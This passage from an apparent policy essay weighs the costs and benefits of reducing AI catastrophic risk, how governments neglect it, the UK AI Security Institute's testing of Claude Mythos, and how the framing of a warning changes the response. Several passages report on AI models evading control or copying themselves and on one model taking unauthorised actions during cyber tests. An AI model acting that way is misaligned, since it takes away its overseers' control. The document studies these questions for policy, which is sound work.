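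Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to make the test hard to pass. With a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold. The cut in risk is the weak input because it rests on a modest opinion. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

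The AI part of the package depends on this opinion more than the rest does. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. That record alone can justify the pandemic measures, but AI has no similar record. The AI measures are cheap, though, at up to $10 billion for the decade. With the same cautious inputs, they would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

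Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). He values a life at $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He told Gilson (2026), of Stanford's business school, that he is more sure of the scale of the spending than of the exact sum.

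### A smaller disaster, and whose deaths count

A government could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that AI will ever kill billions. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills 10 million people now alive. The expected death toll is 500,000. A policy that cuts the risk from 5% to 4.5% would avert 50,000 expected deaths.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets that value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices, which makes the policy worth $710 billion. But Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. If the deaths fell evenly across the world and the US government counted only its own citizens, the policy would avert 2,000 deaths and be worth $28.4 billion. If the policy cost $100 billion, its benefits would far exceed its cost when all deaths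 are counted, but not when only American deaths are.

| Deaths that the state counts | Deaths averted | Value today | Value if the benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 3% | The same, discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | $710bn | $528bn | $361bn |
| Half | 25,000 | $355bn | $264bn | $180bn |
| 4% | 2,000 | $28.4bn | $21.1bn | $14.4bn |

The backfire argument disputes the assumption that deaths would be spread evenly. If the disaster began in the country that built the AI, and half the victims lived there, the policy would be worth $355 billion to that country alone. A $100 billion policy breaks even once the country's own people make up about 14% of the dead. The policy's estimated value can therefore change a great deal even when a government counts only the benefits to its own living citizens.

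States sometimes count harm to other countries, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions. A measure too expensive for one country can also be worthwhile for several that share the cost. Deaths are only part of what a state could lose. A failure that disabled its payments system or air defences might kill few people and still be a national disaster, and a calculation based on the value of a life would leave out most of that harm.

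### Where the far future still changes the answer

Longtermism matters most for spending beyond the level that an ordinary cost-benefit test allows. Shulman and Thornley describe a hypothetical government that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a government and that the extra spending would add little safety.

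Their reason is that each precaution reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point. The argument is persuasive if the best measures against AI are cheap, such as research and testing. If the only effective measure were a long and costly halt to development, the two views could recommend very different policies.

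Some precautions do almost nothing for people alive today. Refuges, for example, would save few of them but might let humanity recover from a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for such precautions on how much citizens choose to give for the sake of the future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

The two views also differ on how much worse extinction is than a lesser catastrophe. If only present people count, killing all 8 billion of them is 1.6 times as bad as killing 5 billion. A longtermist thinks the gap is far larger, because 3 billion survivors could rebuild. Alexander gives the example of a government that can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equal for someone who counts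 only the living, but a longtermist would strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. Alexander doubts that real governments ever face such a neat choice.

Most people do not seem to have a settled view on this. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when respondents were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

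### When present people have something to gain

Leaving out future generations can also make a government less cautious. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this possibility in his reply to Alexander. People who learn how powerful AI could be, and who care mainly about their own generation, may decide that its benefits are worth the risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates how launching superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now.

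The result depends heavily on its inputs. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. With the 1,400-year figure, the threshold is about 44% at a discount rate of 3% a year and about 26% at 7%. If superintelligence made nobody's life longer or better, people alive today should accept no risk. When Bostrom allows for safety work that lowers the danger over time, the best choice in his model is often to delay, though usually by less than ten years.

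In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by contrast, an imaginary planner who adds up welfare over an endless future accepts an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. The models also differ in other ways, so counting future generations doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.28% and 97%.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* has angered people who share the worry about AI. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds its conclusion abhorrent, partly on his own behalf: he is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic said the calculation had almost no relevance to policy. The reply was that counting only existing people is one part of a plausible moral view. The paper gives officials a reason not to move too quickly from "this could kill people alive today" to "we should stop". The first claim doesn't rely on longtermism,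 but whether to stop depends on what people alive today would give up.

### Discounting, rights and false precision

Some critics think that longtermism has damaged policymaking on AI. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, criticizes how longtermists weigh the future. Policymakers discount the future because money has other uses today and because predicted effects may never happen. CEPS argues that longtermists use a discount rate of zero and then pursue human survival to the exclusion of everything else, including how AI could help against climate change and pandemics.

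Discounting affects the distant future far more than the next ten years. At 3% a year, a life saved in a century counts for about a nineteenth of a life saved today, and at 7% for less than an eight-hundredth. A life saved in ten years still counts for about three quarters at the lower rate and half at the higher. Discounting therefore removes most of the longtermist case but leaves most of the present-day one, if a serious AI failure could happen fairly soon. CEPS places superintelligence in the very far future, but this is a forecast about technology, which an official can question without taking a position in ethics. The complaint about neglected benefits is harder to answer, since delaying a useful medical system can also lead to deaths.

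Müller and Spielkamp argue that if you multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations, no present injustice can compete. On their account, the calculation also leaves out human rights because they are hard to count. Karpf similarly thinks that a focus on extinction gives people an excuse to ignore racism and inequality. Counting only the living partly answers Müller and Spielkamp's objection, because the total is finite and a hospital programme can outweigh it. But a cost-benefit test still puts a price on lives, and it cannot include a right that no benefit may override.

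Müller and Spielkamp also accuse both enthusiasts and pessimists of treating superintelligence as inevitable. That criticism has little force against the backfire argument, whose advocates address governments because they think governments can choose whether and how such systems are built.

### When nobody can agree on the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, raise an objection that applies whether or not one cares about the far future. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities used in these calculations. Insurers can estimate risk from past car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can use the record of thousands of small asteroid strikes to estimate how often large ones occur, because physics connects the two,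 but no comparable theory connects today's AI to a future loss of control.

Only personal judgement is left, and it varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

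A good forecasting record does not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. She would greatly overstate very rare dangers, but under one common scoring rule it could take around a hundred million forecasts to expose the error. They also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that produce these estimates. They conclude that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a guess expressed as a percentage does not provide one.

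This objection applies to Shulman and Thornley, who use a 10% figure for AI that is one philosopher's personal estimate. They acknowledge this but reply that the risk often only has to exceed some low value. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy, though she works for Metaculus, a forecasting site. Her view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it sounds, because they welcome forecasts of nearer and clearer events, such as how much armed forces will spend on AI.

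A government with no agreed probability can instead calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. The table gives these probabilities for the disaster that kills 10 million people, without discounting.

| Cost of removing a tenth of the risk | Chance of disaster at which it breaks even, counting all deaths | The same, counting 4% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 0.07% | 1.8% |
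| $100bn | 0.7% | 18% |
| $500bn | 3.5% | 88% |

If the state counts everyone, a minister who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both support the $10 billion policy without settling their disagreement. They need to settle it before spending $500 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is therefore strongest against expensive or restrictive policies, which are their main target.

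The method still requires knowing what a policy would achieve. One reader of their essay pointed out that this is unusually hard with AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable. Nobody knows how dangerous AI would be without any safety work, so "a tenth of the risk" is also a guess. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face may slowly give governments a count of small failures, but governments, unlike asteroid researchers, cannot use that count to estimate how often a large one will happen.

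Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to respond more quickly to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the danger. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

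## Why officials miss the risk, and what in-house expertise changes

A minister can weigh a break-even probability only after hearing the backfire argument and finding time to think about it. Several ordinary features of government make both unlikely, and most have little to do with AI.

### A senior official's day

The best-known description of the problem is "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", an essay that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI developer Anthropic, published in his newsletter in April 2025. (Eschatology is the study of the end of the world.) Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagines a senior policymaker who thinks about a land war in Europe over coffee, inflation over breakfast, and the growing hostility between the United States and China on the drive to work. A classified briefing then lists seventeen groups that are planning attacks. Then a worried young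 person with a PhD arrives and says that "something akin to god is coming in two years", and that everyone will die unless the policymaker acts now.

Clark thinks that people who give this warning often don't realise how strange it sounds. Even a policymaker who takes it seriously has little time for it, because the staff must still deal with constituents' medical problems and policies that affect jobs. The policymaker finds a few spare hours to learn about AI and meets experts who contradict one another. Some dismiss current AI as hype, some call it important but want the government to leave it alone, and some expect it to kill everyone.

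Acting on the warning is harder than learning about it. Export controls anger a large industry, and a new institute takes scarce staff away from other work. To get voluntary commitments, officials must negotiate with companies that can assign more staff and know far more about the technology. A new law uses up political favours and exposes its sponsor to years of hostile scrutiny. If these measures succeed, the policymaker has prevented a disaster that most people had never heard of, and has no good way to know whether the measures made the difference.

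Clark invented this day, and his company has its own interests in AI policy. But his account of overloaded officials matches what some officials told researchers five years earlier.

### Sixteen interviews

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. All had roles that covered AI or biotechnology, though not all dealt with catastrophic risks. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and asked for introductions to others. This got them access to some very senior people, but it means the sample does not represent policymakers in general, and they don't claim that it does.

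The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about the participants' work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments handle those dangers, and what stops them from doing better. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes, without a hypothesis to test.

The first theme is scepticism. Participants thought that existing arrangements were inadequate and that governments would improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 arrived, a health expert who advised governments recalled that the United States rethought its homeland security only after the attacks of September 11, and feared that pandemic preparedness would go the same way. Someone who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to a major international AI crisis would be.

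The second theme is realism about power. Agencies answer to the states that fund them, and those states put their own citizens first. The third theme, influence, is more hopeful. Many participants believed that one person could change policy by choosing the right words at the right time. For example, one participant said that talk of global catastrophe scares senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. The last theme, governance outside of government, covers the hope that professional codes, research funders and investors might achieve what ministries do not.

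A participant who had moved from government research to civil society compared lawmakers, with their crowded agendas, to "single parents with three jobs". In this account, a lack of attention may explain the neglect of distant dangers as much as bad incentives do. Nathan and Hyams similarly distinguish catastrophic risks that are neglected almost by accident, because they are nobody's job, from those neglected because of elections or rivalry between states. A government could fix the first kind of neglect without confronting anyone powerful, but the second is much harder to fix.

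Participants named no new obstacles at the level of individual officials, such as a failure to understand the technology. This is only weak evidence that officials understand it, because people who work on emerging technology know more about it than most of government does, and people often don't notice what they don't know. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT, when few officials had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

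### Thin staffing and short horizons

An overloaded minister could delegate the subject, but often has nobody suitable to delegate it to. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a study of how the US government uses AI, Vaintrob (2025) reports that private-sector job advertisements are four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones. She attributes the government's slow progress partly to a shortage of technical talent and a reluctance among staff to try anything new. The Pentagon is the exception, with 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the officials with the most practical experience of AI mostly see it as a military tool.

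*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments need technical staff to choose priorities, turn them into workable rules and enforce those rules. A senior adviser without a technical background can at most help choose priorities. When Donald Trump returned to office, he gave AI policy to the venture capitalists David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who have both since stepped down. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press) points out that they knew how to invest in technology companies but were not specialists in testing AI models.

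Elections also discourage precautions, because voters notice the cost immediately and may never notice the benefit. A senior epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as an unpredictable event. An AI security programme would have the same difficulty in a year without an emergency.

But short horizons can also push AI up the agenda. After the American midterm elections in November 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That gives politicians a reason to act soon, though voters who are angry about data centres' electricity use are not necessarily asking for protection against loss of control. Bureaucratic rivalry can slow the response. The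 incoming Democratic majority in the House had considered a single panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

### Treating AI as ordinary software

An official who believes that AI does only what an engineer programmed will expect every failure to have a culprit or a faulty line of code. Ordering the company to fix it then seems a simple remedy. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers, found that most of the British lawmakers it met were only loosely familiar with AI. The belief is therefore probably common, though the finding is about familiarity with AI and doesn't measure this belief directly.

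Laws offer some indirect evidence. Reuel and colleagues compared rules from the European Union, the United States and China with what AI researchers could do in 2024. Chinese rules required companies to keep recommendation algorithms oriented towards "mainstream values". A 2022 White House document promised Americans protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems". Developers could not guarantee either outcome, and users could get around the safeguards that developers built.

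Rules like these suggest that their drafters thought companies could control AI if told to. The drafters may instead have known that companies could not yet do this, and written the rules as a goal in the hope that the technology would improve enough to meet it.

Officials can also misjudge AI by considering only what it does today. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his company expected AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons had, while others saw it as more like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. He concedes that the radical effects had not yet appeared and that nobody knew what form they would take, which made good policies hard to design even for people willing to act. Skeptics also had some reason to dismiss the forecast, since it came from a company that profits from excitement about AI.

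The British government, at least, now plans for AI that misbehaves. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". This suggests that the government doesn't assume AI agents will always follow instructions.

### Learning about AI from the companies that sell it

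Governments mostly learn what is happening inside an AI company from the company itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it requires the developer to notify the European Commission when a model crosses that threshold. Reuel and colleagues found that no method existed for checking from outside whether somebody was training a large model, so the Commission relied on the developer's honesty.

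Vaintrob worries that this dependence will deepen as governments buy more AI. A department without experienced staff cannot judge a supplier's product or build an alternative, and the supplier can use its position to influence policy or avoid oversight. This is a problem for the backfire argument, because a government learns whether its country's AI is under control mainly from the company that would lose the most by admitting that it isn't.

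### Looking abroad first

Bessent, Banks and Moolenaar all described AI as a contest with China. This may reflect their personal convictions, but it may also reflect the institutions around them. The US government has trade blacklists, export licences, intelligence agencies and a House committee for dealing with a foreign rival, but very little that an official could use against a danger from an American company's model.

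In late October 2026, a scandal broke over American chipmaker Nvidia's ties to China. Lau and colleagues report that within weeks the Commerce Department had blacklisted seven Asian companies and closed a loophole in its rules on renting restricted chips. Members of Congress rewrote several export-control bills and tried to attach them to the annual defence bill. The centre that tests American AI models, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had no permanent head at the time.

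The comparison is a little unfair, since a spy story would attract attention in any field. It still suggests that officials already have ways to respond to an alarm about China, while someone would first have to create them for an alarm about American AI. Nathan and Hyams list strategic and economic competition among the obstacles that policymakers feel least able to change. One participant, the director of a non-governmental organisation, said that strict safeguards in one country might drive businesses to another.

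### Ignorance, disagreement and preference

A government can understand what AI companies are building and still not nationalise or ban them. An official might expect the companies to fail, or think that a state monopoly on superintelligence would be worse. People who worry about AI sometimes treat a government's inaction as proof that it does not understand. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a LessWrong discussion of the Biden administration's thinking, one commenter argues that the government "hasn't a clue" because it would nationalise or ban the companies if it understood what they were building.

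Another commenter in the same discussion thinks the US vice-president, JD Vance, believes that AI will be extremely powerful and that the country should accelerate without safety measures. If that is accurate, Vance accepts the proposition about capability but either rejects the ones about control or is willing to accept the danger in order to win.

Informed disagreement differs from both of these positions. When Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as a major advance in hacking ability, sceptics replied with evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays their point that a rival model, GPT-5.5, was about as good on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. An official who makes this argument has followed the subject closely. But the argument concerns the size of one advance, and an official could accept it and still think developers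 cannot control much stronger systems.

A government can understand the danger well and still deliberately put growth or military advantage first. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership". Commissioning the report shows that the administration was at least aware of the risks.

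These differences affect what will change an official's mind. A briefing can help an official who doesn't know the argument, but one who disagrees with it needs better evidence, such as test results. An official who puts military advantage first may already know everything in the briefing, and will be persuaded only by something that affects that advantage, such as a reason to think the country's own AI would endanger its armed forces. Even an official who agrees may not act. Nathan and Hyams point out that senior officials have long accepted the science of climate change without acting decisively on it.

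### How an AI security institute works

A government can reduce its ignorance, and some of its dependence on companies, by hiring people who can examine AI models. Britain has gone furthest with this. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Its staff study misuse, such as using models to help with cyberattacks. They also study questions much closer to the backfire argument: how reliably models behave as intended, whether people can oversee a somewhat misaligned model, and whether models can copy themselves or evade control.

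A car-safety agency can buy a car and drive it into a wall, but an institute that wants to examine a model before its release has to ask the developer for it. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public never sees, and internal security information. The researchers also tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic used what they found to improve its defences. A test after release can still find the same flaws, but by then the public is already using the model.

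The test itself may be a capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide a piece of secret text in a computer system with deliberate weaknesses and the model has to break in and find it. It may also be a longer simulation, in which the model has to work its way through an imitation company network and each step depends on the one before. Testing an agent properly also means reading everything it did along the way. Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking went through would miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

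The last step is advice, which the British institute is unusually well placed to give because it sits in a minister's department and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But somebody still has to translate the findings for officials. A health security specialist told Nathan and Hyams that when a health ministry asks the Treasury for money for "preparedness", the Treasury asks what the word means and what return it will get, and there is no standard answer. A finding that a model sometimes resists oversight would be even harder to put in a budget request.

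### From a test to a ministers' letter

The institute's examination of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because much of what happened between the tests and the decision is public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute had early access and had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with earlier ones.

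The model succeeded in 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, from about 7% to 65%.

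The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result may exaggerate how well the model would do against a well-run company. But in July the AI Security Institute warned that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do, because the result depends on how much computing power the testers pay for (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

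Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two ministers told British business leaders in a letter that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They added that, in the institute's assessment, the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Taken literally, this means capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, up from a little under threefold.

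In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis did not mention that the test had only three successes in ten and no defenders, and they did not say exactly what was doubling. A business leader who read only the letter would get the right general idea but could not judge how strong the evidence for it was.

The letter then asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the government recommends the same measures against traditional attacks. Nathan and Hyams noticed the same habit in their interviews. When asked about a future threat, officials quickly turned to what they could achieve by extending existing practice. This is sensible when existing practice works, as basic security does against many attackers, but it helps less with a danger that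 has no established remedy.

Other effects followed more slowly. By late April, according to Reuters, Kendall was telling reporters that the evaluation had made other countries keen to learn from the institute. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury justified the money by citing the institute's testing and research in general, so it is unclear how much the Mythos result contributed to the decision.

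Here the evidence led to action quickly and fairly faithfully, but all of it concerns misuse. The letter warns about criminals and does not mention a model acting against its own developer. In its November letter to Burnham, which he quoted in Parliament, the institute also questioned whether current safety techniques will be enough for much stronger systems. Ministers had a response ready for the warning about criminals, but they do not yet have one for this concern.

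### Britain and the United States in late 2026

America's counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a small, recently renamed unit of the Commerce Department. It evaluates advanced models and has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before release. The Associated Press reported in November that the center receives $10 million a year, has lost staff and has stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

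| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66m, with a further £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure in the Associated Press report, which calls the centre "tiny" |
| Head | An interim director, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ | An acting director, who also runs the parent institute |
| Place in government | Science and technology department, with a senior member advising the prime minister | Commerce Department, with staff informally reporting to the White House |
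| Publication | Publishes evaluations and testing tools | Has stopped publishing its research |

The gap could narrow. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the American centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that a bill Obernolte co-wrote would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. He hoped the House would pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

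The centre is also moving closer to the president. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would go to work at the White House. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring more attention and money.

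The British institute is also close to the head of government, so closeness alone is not the problem. The more important difference is that the British institute publishes, and anyone can compare its account of the Mythos test with what the ministers wrote and see what they left out. Because the American centre does not publish, nobody outside government can make that comparison in the United States.

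### Fellowships and exercises

Permanent institutes are expensive and slow to build, so governments and foundations also lend experts to officials temporarily. Technical fellowships place people with scientific training in ministries or legislators' offices. The clearest evidence of their effect is anecdotal. A participant in the Nathan and Hyams study who worked to influence legislators said he had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. He helped the aide make a small wording change in a directive, which steered a significant amount of money into research on the ethics of the issue. The participant said the member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

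That was a lobbyist's account of his own success, and the aide was not a fellow. It still shows why a technically informed assistant could matter, because the office acted without its head understanding the reason. This also makes fellowships hard to evaluate. A study that tested only the legislators, or counted only new laws, would miss the changed wording. A fair test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

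Vaintrob proposes keeping teams of AI experts ready to join the government at short notice in an emergency. She worries that an administration which has neglected AI for years will adopt it in a rush after a crisis, with nobody on hand to spot the dangers. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a more modest effort. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what went wrong, though some of those contacts will presumably work for the company whose system failed.

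Crisis exercises let officials practise on an invented emergency. In Intelligence Rising, one of the better-documented examples, participants play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), and believed the game had exposed participants to the complexities of governing AI. They relied on facilitators' observations, which cannot show whether participants made different decisions back at work.

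A good exercise can also have little effect if nobody acts on its lessons. Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016 in an exercise called Cygnus, but its official Covid-19 inquiry later found that the government had failed to learn enough from such exercises before the pandemic.

### Objections to the institutes

The British institute's weakest point is that developers can refuse it access. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall. Ticong notes that Anthropic was limiting this model to selected American organisations because of its abilities in cyber security and biology. This doesn't fully explain the refusal, since the company had also restricted the previous version and still let the institute test it.

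A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the previous version took unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the new model in response. But a company that disliked a finding could withhold its next model, which gives an institute that needs access a reason to be careful about what it says. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners. Private evaluation firms have the same problem, because the companies they inspect can limit their access or stop using them.

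More money will not solve this, and some of it increases the dependence. The British announcement of £120 million for the institute also included a laboratory for detecting biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. A law could help by giving the government the right to inspect models before release. Lau and colleagues report that US Representative Lori Trahan is working on a bill that would add disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new ones. A British law would have less force against a company that can develop its models in America and choose not to offer them in Britain.

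A second objection is that the people who advise governments about AI come from too few institutions. The British institute's leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and GCHQ. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the international report on AI safety, sits on the institute's advisory board. People with this background are more likely than most to think superintelligence is possible and worth worrying about. A participant in Nathan and Hyams's study, speaking about science policy in general, warned against rules "shaped by the lived experiences of a few".

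The objection has less force against the test results themselves, since a model either finds the hidden text or doesn't, whatever the tester believes about the future. But the staff must use judgement to decide which dangers to test for and what a result implies for models that do not exist yet. An economist who studies how slowly companies adopt technology, or a specialist in discrimination law, might disagree with the present staff on those questions for good reasons. Recruiting outside the AI companies would help, but few people elsewhere have worked with the most advanced models. An administration can also err in the opposite direction, as Trump's did when it relied on two technology investors.

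Finally, ministers may ignore what an institute tells them. The institute in London can advise, and some developers act on its findings, but others make the decisions. In April the advice was easy to take because the recommended measures were cheap and already government policy. Advice to delay a profitable model, or to keep one out of a ministry that wanted it, would be much harder to accept. In Washington it is hard even to tell whether anyone is ignoring the advice. Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems, and the centre was still not publishing in November.

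## How the framing of the warning changes the response

British ministers could act on the tests of Claude Mythos Preview within days because the warning concerned criminals, and the government already had advice about them. Anyone who warns a government about AI has to choose which danger to describe, a choice researchers call framing. The warning may be that AI could end humanity, harm the state that builds it, strengthen that state's enemies, or do damage people can already see, such as taking their jobs.

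| Framing | What an official has to believe | Policies it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | AI may far exceed human ability, nobody can reliably control it, and a failure could be worldwide and permanent | An international halt to superintelligence, or strict limits on it |
| Harm to the developing state | Developers cannot guarantee what their AI will do, and the country that builds and adopts it first is exposed first | Independent tests of the country's own models, limits on what AI may run in banks, ministries and armed forces, and verified restraint with rivals |
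| Misuse by enemies | AI gives criminals and hostile states new abilities | Restricted access, protection against theft, export controls, and stronger cyber and biological defences |
| Present harms | AI products, and employers who use them, are already hurting people | Help for displaced workers, legal liability for harmful products, audits, and age limits for chatbots |

The misuse framing and the backfire argument can lead to opposite policies. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into power stations. An official who fears misuse will want the model in a guarded government laboratory, out of reach of thieves and the public. But if the developers cannot control the model, guarding it does not solve the problem, and moving it onto the state's own computers may increase the danger to the state.

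The extinction framing requires an official to believe the most. An official who doubts that AI could kill everyone may dismiss the whole warning, even though a system could disable a payments network with far less power. But fear of extinction gives officials a reason to care about every country's AI. An official who hears only the backfire argument might neglect an uncontrolled system abroad.

Officials do not need a forecast to recognize present harms, because they can meet the people affected. But responses to these harms, such as retraining office workers or keeping children off chatbots, do not make the most advanced models easier to control.

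### A message test in which extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these framings on 1,063 people in the United States. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The survey ran online on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and for each question picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

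This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average, so each message was shown roughly 3,500 times. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

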